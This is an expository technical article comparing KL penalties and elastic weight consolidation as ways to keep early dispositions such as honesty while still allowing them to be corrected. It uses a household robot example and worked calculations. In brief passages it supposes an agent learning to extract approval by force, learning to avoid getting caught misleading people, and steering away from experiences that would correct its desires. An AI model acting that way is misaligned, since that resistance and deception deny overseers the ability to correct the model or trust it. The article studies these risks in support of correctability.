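# Soft anchoring of learned values through KL penalties and elastic weight consolidation

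## What it means to freeze a learned disposition partly

Soft anchoring limits how far a machine-learning system drifts from what it learned earlier when it is trained further. The trainer stores an earlier state of the system and adds a penalty, called an anchor, that grows as the system moves away from that state. There are two main versions. KL penalties compare the system's present choices with those of the stored copy. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), compares the internal numbers that produce the choices, and most strongly protects those that mattered most for earlier learning.

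EWC began as a way to protect skills, such as recognising handwritten digits or playing video games. This section concerns dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act or evaluate in a certain way, such as admitting a mistake when a lie would go unnoticed. A designer may discover years later that an early disposition was wrong and want to change it, a difficulty that mostly does not arise with skills.

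Researchers in continual learning, the study of systems that learn one thing after another, call the underlying conflict the stability-plasticity tradeoff. *FIRE* (2026) defines stability as preserving earlier knowledge under new data, and plasticity as the ability to adapt to new tasks. Strong stability can make a model rigid, and too much plasticity can make it forget what it learned before.

### Three stages of learning

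A household robot might be trained in three stages. In the short first stage, its makers shape its dispositions, and it learns to tell people the truth. In the long second stage, it learns about the world and takes on new work, under a reward that only approximates what its makers want. Somebody then notices that the robot also tells residents about each other's private affairs, a habit it picked up in the first stage along with its honesty. In the third stage, its makers try to correct this habit.

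Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, gives a reason to reduce plasticity after the first stage. He considers a hypothetical "brain-like" agent with two learning processes running at once. One improves the agent's world model, and the other adjusts its desires to match a reward function. For example, a person who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda updates their world model but not their desires, while a person who finds a new hobby pleasant gains a desire. Any reward function that people can write down has errors, and the longer the second process runs, the more closely the desires fit those errors too. If human approval is part of the reward, a sufficiently capable agent may learn to extract approval by force. The agent must keep updating its world model to be useful, but developers could stop or limit the updates to its desires.

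Sensitive periods in biology are similar. Frankenhuis and Walasek (2019), in *Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods*, define one as a stretch of life in which experience shapes a trait more than the same experience would at other times. In many of the mathematical models they review, plasticity declines because the animal has learned what its surroundings are like. The period can last longer when reliable information is scarce. Young zebra finches without a tutor, for example, stay able to learn song for longer than usual. *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods when the reliability of cues varies* surveys earlier models and also finds that organisms that resolve their uncertainty faster often lose plasticity earlier. The animal stops adjusting because further evidence has little to add, whereas in Byrnes's case the designer wants to limit the agent's adjustment because further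 reward may do damage.

Byrnes thinks stopping all desire-updating at once is too crude. The desires this locked in would depend on the order in which the agent happened to acquire them, perhaps even on the random seed. He sees a worse problem in that the concepts the desires attach to keep changing. If an agent desires "human flourishing", its notion of flourishing changes as it learns about the world, so the frozen desire comes to have a different object. The early desire may also have been wrong from the start. Byrnes suspects that a system would learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because getting caught produces the visible reaction. He does not resolve the dilemma or propose soft anchors as a solution. He considers selective pauses in desire-updating, and regards the KL penalties used on language models as largely a separate matter, because they restrain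 behaviour and he is worried about desires.

Evolutionary modelling gives some independent support for keeping a little plasticity. Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan (2022), in *Sensitive periods, but not critical periods, evolve in a fluctuating environment*, computed the best developmental strategy for an organism that builds its traits in irreversible steps over ten periods while its surroundings switch between two states. A critical period, in which plasticity begins and then drops to zero, was never the best strategy. Some organisms did best with no plasticity at all. For example, following the inherited guess worked best when one state was more common than the other and cues were right only 55 per cent of the time. The comparison is limited because the model gives plasticity no fitness penalty and assumes that all adjustment ends at adulthood, so it provides no evidence about systems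 that keep learning indefinitely.

*The evolution of reversible plasticity in stable environments* (Walasek, Panchanathan and Frankenhuis, 2025) is a closer parallel to the third stage. In its model, the environment never changes within an organism's lifetime, but the organism starts out unsure what that environment is. The ability to dismantle earlier development still evolved. When the inherited guess was informative, dismantling was most common with cues that were right 75 per cent of the time, which made them reliable enough to act on but still able to mislead. The advantage was modest. An organism that could undo only one step at a time never did better by undoing than by some other choice, and undoing was strictly the best choice only when a single period was enough to remove everything built toward one target. These calculations about idealised organisms prove nothing about neural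 networks. They do weaken the argument that a stable world is enough to justify an irrevocable commitment, because a designer who is unsure whether the first stage went well has the same uncertainty as the organism.

### Parameters, forgetting and two measures of change

A neural network's weights, also called parameters, are the adjustable numbers that turn its input into its output. The loss measures how badly the output misses the target. If the loss is the squared error, a target of 1 and an output of 0.4 give a loss of 0.36. Training repeatedly shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose what to do. If asked who broke the vase, the robot might own up with probability 0.9 and deny it with probability 0.1, and those two probabilities are its policy for that situation. A reference policy is a fixed earlier copy of the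 policy, kept for comparison.

Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. Kirkpatrick and colleagues explain that it happens because training on task B changes the weights that task A depended on, and B's loss does not measure the damage. They trained agents on sets of ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game so that human-level play counted as 1. With ordinary training, the total score across all ten games stayed below 1. Mixing old data with the new prevents forgetting, but the trainer must then store and replay more data with every added task.

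KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Suppose later training moves the robot's policy about the vase from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5. For each answer, take the logarithm of the old probability divided by the new one, weight it by the old probability, and add up:

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. Swapping the two distributions changes the KL divergence to 0.51 nats, so the measure is not symmetric, and a trainer has to choose which direction to use.

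Fisher information measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to a small change in a parameter. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, compute it as the average squared slope of the log-probability. For small changes, the KL divergence is about half the Fisher information times the square of the change. Suppose a single weight sets the robot's chance of owning up through an S-shaped logistic curve. When that chance is 0.5, the Fisher information is 0.25, and raising the weight by 0.2 lifts the chance to 0.55. When the chance is 0.99, the Fisher information is about 0.01, and the same change in the weight lifts the chance only to 0.992. A penalty scaled by Fisher information would therefore be about 25 times larger for the undecided robot than for the confident one.

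### From free learning to hard freezing

The whole range of options fits into an example with one weight, w. After the first stage it sits at a. New training on its own would carry it to b, and its loss is h/2 × (w − b)², where h says how steeply the loss rises on either side of b. The anchor adds k/2 × (w − a)². Training settles where the two pulls cancel, that is where h(w − b) + k(w − a) = 0, which gives

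w = (hb + ka) / (h + k)

This is an average of the old value and the new one, weighted by the stiffness of each pull. With a = 0, b = 1 and h = 1:

| Anchor stiffness k | Weight settles at | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | free learning |
| 1 | 0.5 | equal pulls |
| 9 | 0.1 | strong anchor |
| infinite | 0 | hard freezing |

In practice, engineers freeze a weight by leaving it out of the updates, since a very stiff penalty makes ordinary training steps overshoot. With any finite penalty, the weight can still move. If the new training pulls with h = 81 against k = 9, the weight goes to 0.9. This makes a soft anchor attractive to someone who expects to need a correction, but it is also the method's weakness, because the formula gives the same result for a strong correction and an equally strong harmful pressure.

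Unlike a lower learning rate, an anchor changes where a weight settles. The two are easy to confuse, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues themselves describe EWC as slowing learning on important weights. In the one-weight case, cutting the learning rate to a tenth makes the weight take about ten times as long to reach b, but it still gets there. An anchor exerts no pull while the weight is still at a, so the first step is as large as it would be without the anchor, but the weight settles short of b. Over a long second stage, the anchor therefore caps the drift as long as the pressure does not grow, while a low learning rate only postpones it.

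Partial freezing can work in real networks, which have millions of weights or more, because many different settings of the weights perform equally well. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that a good solution to the new task therefore probably lies near the old one. Whether training finds it depends on how the stiffness is spread across the weights. They trained a network on handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in one fixed way, then on digits with a different shuffle. An equally stiff penalty on every weight preserved much of the network's performance on the old task but left too little freedom to learn the new one properly. When the stiffness was proportional to each weight's importance to the old task, the network learned the new task and still performed well on the old one.

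Stiffness can also vary with the situation. Byrnes conjectures that human compassion works partly this way, with the brain's learned detector of other people updating only when someone is actually present to the senses. At other times the detector would stay active, but its learning rate would be zero. The same trait would then alternate between hard freezing and free learning. Another option is to leave the old network in place and add to it. *Towards Continual Task Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (McCaffary, 2021) describes progressive networks, which gain a new sub-network for each task, with connections to the earlier ones. They resist forgetting well but grow with every task. It is also doubtful that they would help with the robot's gossiping, because there the old behaviour itself has to change.

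### Retention and correctability

Retention is how much of the early disposition survives later training. Correctability is how readily later training can change an early disposition that turns out to be wrong. In the one-weight case, retention is the fraction of the distance to b that the weight does not move, k/(h + k). If a correction pulls with stiffness c, correctability is the fraction of the distance to the corrected value that the weight does move, c/(c + k). When h and c are equal, retention and correctability add up to one.

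This no longer holds with two weights. Suppose one carries the robot's honesty, which the second stage erodes, and the other carries its habit of gossiping, which the second stage doesn't change. All pulls have stiffness 1. An anchor of 9 on both weights keeps 0.9 of the honesty, but the later correction then removes only 0.1 of the gossiping. An anchor of 9 on the honesty weight alone keeps the same amount of honesty and lets the correction remove all of the gossiping. However, this requires knowing in advance which weight to leave unanchored, and the fault was discovered only in the third stage.

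Chaudhry and colleagues make the same separation in their measures for image classifiers. Forgetting is the best accuracy a network ever had on an old task minus its accuracy now. If accuracy on a task runs 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 as later tasks arrive, forgetting is 0.3. Comparing only with the starting value would give 0.2 and miss the improvement to 0.8. Intransigence, the inability to learn something new, is the accuracy on the new task of a reference model trained on all the data together, minus the network's accuracy on that task. They expect a strong regularisation penalty to lower forgetting and raise intransigence. A similar test for dispositions could give an anchored and an unanchored system the same amount of corrective training and compare how much each one changes.

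Combined scores hide whether a system is failing to keep what it should or failing to accept corrections. Suppose one system scores 0.9 on keeping what it should and 0.5 on accepting a correction, and another has the reverse scores. Average accuracy, which *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) identifies as the standard metric in the field, is 0.7 for both. *Continual Learning Beyond Experience Rehearsal and Full Model Surrogates* (2025) instead combines stability S and plasticity P as 2SP/(S + P), which gives a lower score than the average when the two are unequal. Both systems then score 0.64, so a designer still cannot tell which one resists correction and which one is unstable.

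Each score can also mislead on its own. A system may show little forgetting because it never properly acquired the disposition. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 is larger in absolute terms than one from 0.6 to 0.4, but both are losses of a third, so *Improving Plasticity in Online Continual Learning via Collaborative Learning* (2023) replaces absolute with relative forgetting. Average accuracy is measured at the end of each task, and *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* adds a worst-case version that tracks the lowest accuracy an old task reaches in between. If an agent acts while it learns, a temporary lapse in honesty may cause harm before the agent recovers.

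*Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) defines "sample plasticity", the nearest thing to a ready-made score for correctability, as one minus the ratio of the loss on an example after an update to the loss before it, with a floor at zero. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 0.5, the score is 0.75. Because the score covers one update on one example, it cannot be used to tell whether the robot has stopped gossiping or has only learned not to gossip about the case in the training set. It also assumes that the corrective example reaches the learner. Byrnes points out that an agent with enough foresight might avoid experiences that would change its desires, as a person avoids cigarettes for fear of becoming addicted. Such an agent would be hard to correct at any value of k.

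It is still unclear how tightly the two scores constrain each other. Chaudhry and colleagues usually saw one improve as the other worsened, and took this as a sign that the network was full or that the method was wasting its capacity, which leaves room for better methods. *CRL-VLA* (2026), a paper on robots that learn from images and instructions, goes further. Its bound on the stability measure depends on errors in the system's value estimates on old data, while its bound on the plasticity measure depends on the range of rewards in the new task. The paper concludes that no single constraint can regulate both, and that separate mechanisms can deliver stability and plasticity "without trade-offs". The argument for separate controls is persuasive, but the claim of no trade-off is less so, because two quantities that depend on the same weights can still move together even if their upper bounds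 are separate.

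## KL penalties that keep behaviour near a reference policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. The trainer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Because the score only approximates what the raters want, it is a proxy reward, and the trainer usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. With π for the policy in training, ρ for the reference, x for a prompt and y for an answer, the trainer maximises

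average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, ρ)

Here r is the reward, the average is over answers that π produces, and β is the strength of the anchor. The penalty acts on behaviour because it compares the policies' outputs rather than their weights.

### Where the penalty came from

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used such a penalty in *Sequence Tutor* to train networks that composed melodies and generated candidate drug molecules. For the melodies, they trained a network to predict the next note in existing music and kept a fixed copy of it. A second network, starting from the same weights, was then rewarded for following rules of music theory and penalised for diverging from the copy. The penalty was needed because the rules only partly defined good music, and earlier methods that switched to reward training had overwritten what the network learned from data. Listeners found the new melodies significantly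 more pleasing than those of the original network.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, combined the penalty with human ratings. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. After 5,000 comparisons, raters preferred the tuned model to the original 88 per cent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 per cent for description. The penalty kept the output varied and within the range where the reward model was accurate. It also kept the text coherent and on topic, which the raters' instructions did not cover. This last use is the closest to preserving an early disposition, because the penalty maintained qualities that the reward left out.

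*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) changed the reference policy to a model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the same recipe to InstructGPT, OpenAI's model for general instructions. Scores on public language benchmarks fell despite the KL penalty, so the team added a second term that rewarded the model for predicting text from its original training data.

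### The best policy and the cost of a change

The objective has an exact solution. KL(π, ρ) is the average of ln(π/ρ) over answers from π, so for a single prompt the trainer is maximising the average of r − β ln(π/ρ). Now define a new distribution

π*(y) = ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives r = β ln(π*/ρ) + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective leaves

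β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions agree, so the best policy is π*. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) states the solution in the same form. Training may not reach π*. Ziegler and colleagues estimated π* for a reward they knew exactly and found a significant gap between it and the trained policy after two million training episodes, which longer training largely closed.

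Z cancels when the formula compares two answers, a and b:

π*(a)/π*(b) = ρ(a)/ρ(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

A reward gap of β ln m multiplies the odds of a over b by m. A gap of 0.69β doubles the odds, and each additional 2.3β multiplies them by ten.

Suppose a resident asks the household robot what another resident was doing last night. The reference policy gossips with probability 0.99 and declines to answer with probability 0.01. The makers now set the reward for declining 1 higher than the reward for gossiping.

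| β | Odds of declining multiplied by | Robot declines | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 4.56 nats |
| about 0.22 | 99 | 50% | 1.61 nats |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 0.08 nats |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.01 nats |

The same correction almost eliminates the habit at β = 0.1 and barely affects it at β = 0.5. At β = 1, the makers would need a reward gap of 4.6 to reach even odds.

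A faulty reward moves the robot as far as an equally strong correction, as in the one-weight example. A single β can still be useful if the errors are smaller than the corrections. Suppose the reference policy also lies 1 per cent of the time. At β = 0.2, a mistaken reward gap of 0.3 in favour of lying raises that rate to 4.3 per cent, while a corrective gap of 1 raises the rate of declining from 1 per cent to 60 per cent. To rely on this difference, a designer would have to know in advance that the errors will be smaller than the corrections.

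The starting probabilities also matter. If the reference policy already declined half the time, a gap of 1 at β = 0.5 would raise that to 88 per cent instead of 6.9. The anchor therefore most strongly protects whatever the reference does most consistently, including its faults. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) deliberately strengthens this effect by weighting the penalty at each step by the old model's confidence. On addition problems, the weighted version outperformed the standard penalty because it left the model freer to explore where the old model was unsure. The paper acknowledges that this does not solve the problem of an overconfident old model, which is the main difficulty in the robot's case because the old model gives the habit a 99 per cent probability.

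If the reference policy gives an action zero probability, no finite reward can bring it back, because zero times exp(r/β) is still zero. Language models normally give every answer some probability, but very unlikely answers can still be out of reach in practice because the policy is trained only on answers it produces. An answer with a starting probability of one in a million would appear about twice in the two million episodes that Ziegler and colleagues ran, unless its probability rose during training. A trainer who wants such an answer has to demonstrate it first. Similarly, no finite penalty can completely remove an action that the reference sometimes takes.

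### The reference as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the solution a second interpretation, as a Bayesian update. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and then renormalises. The formula for π* does the same, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the strength of the evidence. For the robot, the prior odds on declining are 1 to 99, and the reward is the evidence that shifts them. A smaller β makes the same reward count as stronger evidence.

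In this view the penalty is needed even when the reward is perfect. Without it, the policy that maximises reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, a failure that Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. They concede that users may want only the single best output in translation or summarisation, but reply that a full distribution still shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most likely output is often poor. They also note that Generative Distributional Control gets comparable results by minimising a divergence from a target distribution in a way not equivalent to reinforcement learning. From this they argue that closeness to a target distribution, more than reward maximisation, explains why the standard recipe works.

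On this account, a correction might fail because the target π* is wrong or because training has not reached it. If the robot still gossips 93 per cent of the time at β = 0.5, it has reached the target, and more training with the same reward will not help. The same rate at β = 0.1 means that training is incomplete.

The comparison with Bayesian belief fails for repeated evidence. In ordinary Bayesian updating, independent observations accumulate and eventually outweigh any nonzero prior. Under a KL penalty, the optimum depends on the size of the reward gap, not on how often the trainer applies it. At β = 0.5, repeating the same correction ten thousand times moves the robot towards declining 6.9 per cent of the time, but not beyond that. To go further, the trainer has to increase the gap, lower β or adopt a new reference. This limit helps retention if the second stage is long and its errors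 are small and steady, but it hinders correction if people can only give mild feedback.

The prior also doesn't have to be based on evidence. The robot's honesty and its gossiping may have the same probability under the reference policy, even though its makers intended only one of them. Korbak and colleagues also note that their theory does not explain why average reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence in other researchers' experiments, and that it offers little guidance on choosing β.

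### Applying the penalty during training

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the answer's log-ratio, ln(π/ρ), is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Trainers therefore usually subtract β times the log-ratio at each token, while the reward model scores only the finished answer. Small changes add up over a long answer. If the new policy makes each of 100 tokens 5 per cent more probable than the reference does, the answer's log-ratio is 4.9, about as large as the shift that nearly eliminated the robot's gossiping.

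There are too many possible answers to sum over, so trainers estimate the divergence from samples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual implementation, in which the current model writes an answer, both models compute the log-probability of each token in it, and the difference is the estimate. In the earlier example of the broken vase, the reference policy admitted fault with probability 0.9 and the new policy with probability 0.5. If the sampled answer is an admission, the estimate is ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59. If it is a denial, the estimate is ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61. The new policy gives each answer half the time, so the estimates average to the true value, 0.51 nats. A single estimate can be negative even though the divergence cannot, so trainers need many samples.

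The strength of a KL penalty depends on β relative to the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward to have a variance of 1 on the original model's outputs, and used a fixed β of 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. On that scale, if training reached the optimum at β = 0.1, a summary's odds over one scoring a standard deviation lower would rise 22,026-fold. For InstructGPT, coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02, which, like those of Ziegler and colleagues, are weak anchors against any consistent difference in reward.

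The right value of β also depends on the quality of the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared reward models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. With the smaller one, overall performance dropped sharply as β fell, while the larger one gave better results at a lower β. A trainer who trusts the reward model more can therefore use a weaker KL penalty, but this test measured overall performance, not whether particular early dispositions survived.

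An alternative to fixing β is to set a target divergence from the original model and adjust β to meet it. Ziegler and colleagues did this in some experiments because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. Their targets were 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text. A controller raises β when the measured divergence is above the target and lowers it when the divergence is below. It changes β by at most 2 per cent per step, so doubling β takes about 35 steps.

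Adapting β affects correctability, because multiplying both the reward and β by ten leaves π* unchanged. With a fixed β, a stronger correction moves the policy further, but a controller with a fixed KL target raises β until the extra movement disappears. In the gossiping example, a target of 1.61 nats leaves the robot declining half the time whether the reward gap is 1 or 100. A tiny gap would eventually produce the same result, because the controller would keep lowering β. The adaptive version therefore limits drift predictably, but the amount of drift no longer depends on how strong the pressure is.

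### Reversing the direction of the divergence

A trainer could also penalise KL(ρ, π), which averages over the reference's answers instead of the new policy's. Setting the derivative of this objective to zero gives a different optimum:

π(y) = β × ρ(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is a number chosen to make the probabilities add up to one. With the same starting probabilities and a reward gap of 1, the robot declines as follows:

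| β | Usual direction, KL(π, ρ) | Reversed direction, KL(ρ, π) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 90.1% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 51.0% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 10.0% |

The reversed penalty makes it easier to take up a rare action and harder to abandon a common one. It weights each action by its reference probability, so a rare action adds little to the total, while the penalty grows without limit as the probability of a common action approaches zero. At β = 0.5 the correction changes the robot's behaviour much more than it does under the usual penalty, but at β = 0.1 the robot still gossips about one time in ten.

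The reversed penalty even allows actions that the reference policy never takes. If the reference always gossips, the best policy declines to gossip with probability 1 − β when β is below 1, which is 90 per cent at β = 0.1. Training would still have to find that action, however, and a policy that starts as a copy of the reference would never produce it. The reversed penalty has an advantage when the habit to remove is strong and a partial change is acceptable, but it is a poor choice when the old behaviour has to stop altogether.

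Generative Distributional Control, which Korbak and colleagues discuss, reverses a different divergence. It keeps π* as the target and changes how the model approximates it, whereas the calculation above changes the target.

### A fixed reference and a limit on each update

Many RLHF systems use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which has its own limit on how much the policy changes in each round of updates. Before each round, PPO stores the policy that generated the latest batch of answers. It then divides each token's new probability by its probability under the stored policy, and clips this ratio so that pushing it beyond a narrow range doesn't improve the training objective any further. This prevents sudden, destabilising jumps. The next round measures change from the updated policy, so the limit moves along with training.

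*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.28. If an action's probability starts at 1 per cent and rises by a factor of 1.28 each round, it passes 50 per cent after 16 rounds without any step exceeding the limit. Clipping therefore slows drift, as a low learning rate does, but doesn't cap it. Jaques and colleagues drew this distinction in 2016, when they contrasted their fixed copy with an earlier method that used the previous iteration's policy as its prior.

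He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that the two restrictions conflict. The policy has to stay close to both its starting point and its current position, and as these move apart, fewer policies satisfy both. Their alternative uses two KL penalties with total strength β. A share α of that strength applies to divergence from the starting model, and the rest to divergence from the current policy. In a helpfulness test judged by another language model, two versions of this method beat the starting model 88 and 90 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for standard PPO.

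In their formula, the optimum for one round is proportional to ρ^α × (current policy)^(1 − α) × exp(r/β). If the reward stays the same and the rounds continue until the policy stops changing, the current policy cancels out and leaves ρ × exp(r/(αβ)). The penalty toward the current policy therefore has no effect on the end point, and the long-run anchor has strength αβ, which is a tenth of β when α = 0.1. This weaker anchor probably accounts for some of the improvement, but it cannot account for all of it, because He and colleagues also report higher reward at the same divergence from the starting model.

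### Which developers have dropped the penalty

Since 2025, several developers have trained reasoning models without a KL penalty that anchors them to a fixed reference policy. The influential recipe in *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, builds on GRPO, an algorithm that originally included the penalty. DAPO keeps the clipping but drops the penalty. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to produce very long chains of reasoning, and *AgentMath* (2025), which trains them to solve mathematics problems using code, both follow DAPO in dropping it. The objective in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* also has no reference term.

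*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) explains dropping the KL penalty by saying that divergence from the initial model is acceptable in reasoning training. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that the teams behind two openly released model families, GLM-4.5 and Olmo, have also dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. They say the penalty slows training and may not improve performance.

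These decisions make sense if the purpose of the anchor is to keep the reward accurate, which is the purpose most of the RLHF literature emphasises. A learned reward model becomes unreliable when the policy moves far from the answers used to train the reward model. A rule that compares a final answer with the known solution does not lose accuracy in this way, though it can still reward the wrong thing, for example by leading a model to concentrate on the required format.

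The argument does not extend to preserving early dispositions. A rule that checks sums does not measure whether the model is still honest with its users. If reasoning training makes the model less honest, neither the reward nor the clipping will restore its honesty. We would need evidence other than higher mathematics scores to know whether this is common.

The penalty remains more common where the reward comes from human preferences. Ackermann et al. describe it as the most common way of keeping a learned reward accurate, and warn that without it the policy may exploit reward models and language models used as judges. He et al. treat the penalty as a choice that depends on the task. Neither paper establishes which of the largest commercial developers still use it, or at what strength.

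Some researchers are now trying to replace the KL penalty in preference training as well. Ackermann and colleagues steer training toward regions where small changes to the weights barely change the reward, because they expect the reward to be more accurate there. They explicitly avoid holding the policy near its starting point. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, change the reward to account for possible errors and use KL divergence only to track drift. Their method peaked at 1.43 on a separate reward model that stood in for true quality, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO.

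A method that protects better against a faulty reward does not necessarily retain more of the reference policy's behaviour. In the theory of Wang and colleagues, as the assumed error in the reward grows, the best policy approaches giving every possible answer the same probability. Under a KL penalty, by contrast, the best policy approaches the reference as the penalty's weight β grows.

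## Elastic weight consolidation and other penalties on changed weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) anchors a network's weights instead of its outputs. After the early stage of training, the trainer records each weight's value and a score for how much that weight mattered. Later training penalizes moving a weight away from its recorded value, in proportion to its score, and the trainer can discard the early training data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value.

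### Deriving the penalty from Bayes' rule

The derivation treats the weights, written θ, as unknown quantities and the training data as evidence about them. Call the old task A and the new one B. If their data are independent once the weights are given, Bayes' rule says

log p(θ | data A and B) = log p(data B | θ) + log p(θ | data A) + constant

The first term on the right is minus the loss on the new task. The second is the posterior after the old task, which serves as the prior for the new one. This term contains everything that A's data imply about the weights, so a trainer who could compute it exactly would not need the old data.

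Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so EWC approximates it. Training on A ended at a minimum of −log p(θ | data A), which means that the slope there is zero. Close to the minimum, only the curvature matters. For a single weight with old value a,

−log p(w | data A) ≈ ½ × curvature × (w − a)² + constant

A distribution with a quadratic log-probability is Gaussian. Here its mean is *a* and its variance is one over the curvature, so a sharply curved loss means that the old data determined the weight precisely.

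The full curvature of a network with a million weights is a table with a million million entries. EWC replaces this table with the Fisher information, which is close to the curvature near a good minimum, needs only first derivatives and is never negative. It then keeps only the diagonal of the table, one number F for each weight. The trainer minimises

loss on B + the sum over all weights of λ/2 × F × (w − a)²

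Huszár's *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (2017) shows that a strict derivation would replace λ with the number of old training examples. If the household robot's first stage had 100 examples and a weight had a Fisher information of 0.25, the weight's stiffness would be 25 and its standard deviation 0.2. In practice λ is adjustable, and a designer who sets it above the number of examples treats the first stage as containing more evidence than it did. This may be reasonable for values, but the extra stiffness comes from the designer's choice rather than the data.

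Keeping only the diagonal ignores how weights interact. Suppose the old loss is ½(w1 + w2)², so that only the sum matters. Both diagonal entries are 1, and the EWC penalty at λ = 1 is ½(w1² + w2²). Raising both weights from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the old loss, but the penalty is only 1, which is too weak. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the old loss unchanged, but the penalty is again 1, so EWC needlessly discourages a harmless change.

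### A case with two weights

Suppose the first stage left both weights at 0, with Fisher values of 9 and 1. The new task needs only that they add up to 1, and its loss is 5(w1 + w2 − 1)². With λ = 1, EWC minimises

5(w1 + w2 − 1)² + ½(9w1² + w2²)

Setting both slopes to zero gives 10(w1 + w2 − 1) + 9w1 = 0 and 10(w1 + w2 − 1) + w2 = 0, so w2 = 9w1 and w1 = 10/109. The less important weight moves nine times as far. The table compares this result with ordinary training and with a uniform stiffness of 5, the average of 9 and 1.

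| Anchor | w1 | w2 | Sum | Loss left on the new task | Added to the old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Uniform, stiffness 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| EWC, stiffness 9 and 1 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.38 |

EWC does better on both tasks, and no uniform stiffness would match it on both. A uniform penalty stiff enough to limit the increase in the old loss to 0.38 would reach a sum of only 0.55.

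The advantage depends on whether the new task can be learned by changing weights other than the important one. Suppose instead that the makers want to correct a fault that is entirely in w1, with a corrective loss of 5(w1 − 1)². Under EWC, the weight moves only 0.53 of the way, compared with 0.67 under the uniform penalty. If the fault were in w2, the weight would move 0.91 of the way under EWC. Fisher information does not reflect whether anyone wanted the answers that depend on a weight. If it were computed on first-stage data that include both honest answers and gossip, EWC would stiffen the weights behind both.

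### The original experiments

In the 2016 experiments with shuffled digits from MNIST, a standard image set, Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared EWC with a uniform penalty and with ordinary training using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Earlier researchers had got reasonable results with dropout on at most two shuffles. With EWC, the network learned many more shuffles in sequence, and its error rate grew only modestly.

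They also measured how much two tasks relied on the same weights by comparing the tasks' Fisher information. When only a small square of pixels differed, the tasks shared weights throughout the network. When nearly the whole image differed, the tasks used largely separate weights in the early layers but still shared weights near the output. A correction to an early disposition probably resembles the first case, because the robot that should stop gossiping is still answering the same residents about the same events. If so, much of the correction has to change weights that EWC penalizes changing.

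The Atari experiments were more demanding. Each agent learned ten games from a pool of 19, in a random order that allowed it to return to earlier ones. Agents with EWC learned to play several games, whereas agents with ordinary training scored less than 1 out of a possible 10. The EWC agents still scored lower than ten separate networks, each trained on one game. They also relied on a separate short-term memory and a few reserved parameters for each game, and on a module that recognised which game was being played. Telling the agents directly which game they were playing improved the score only modestly.

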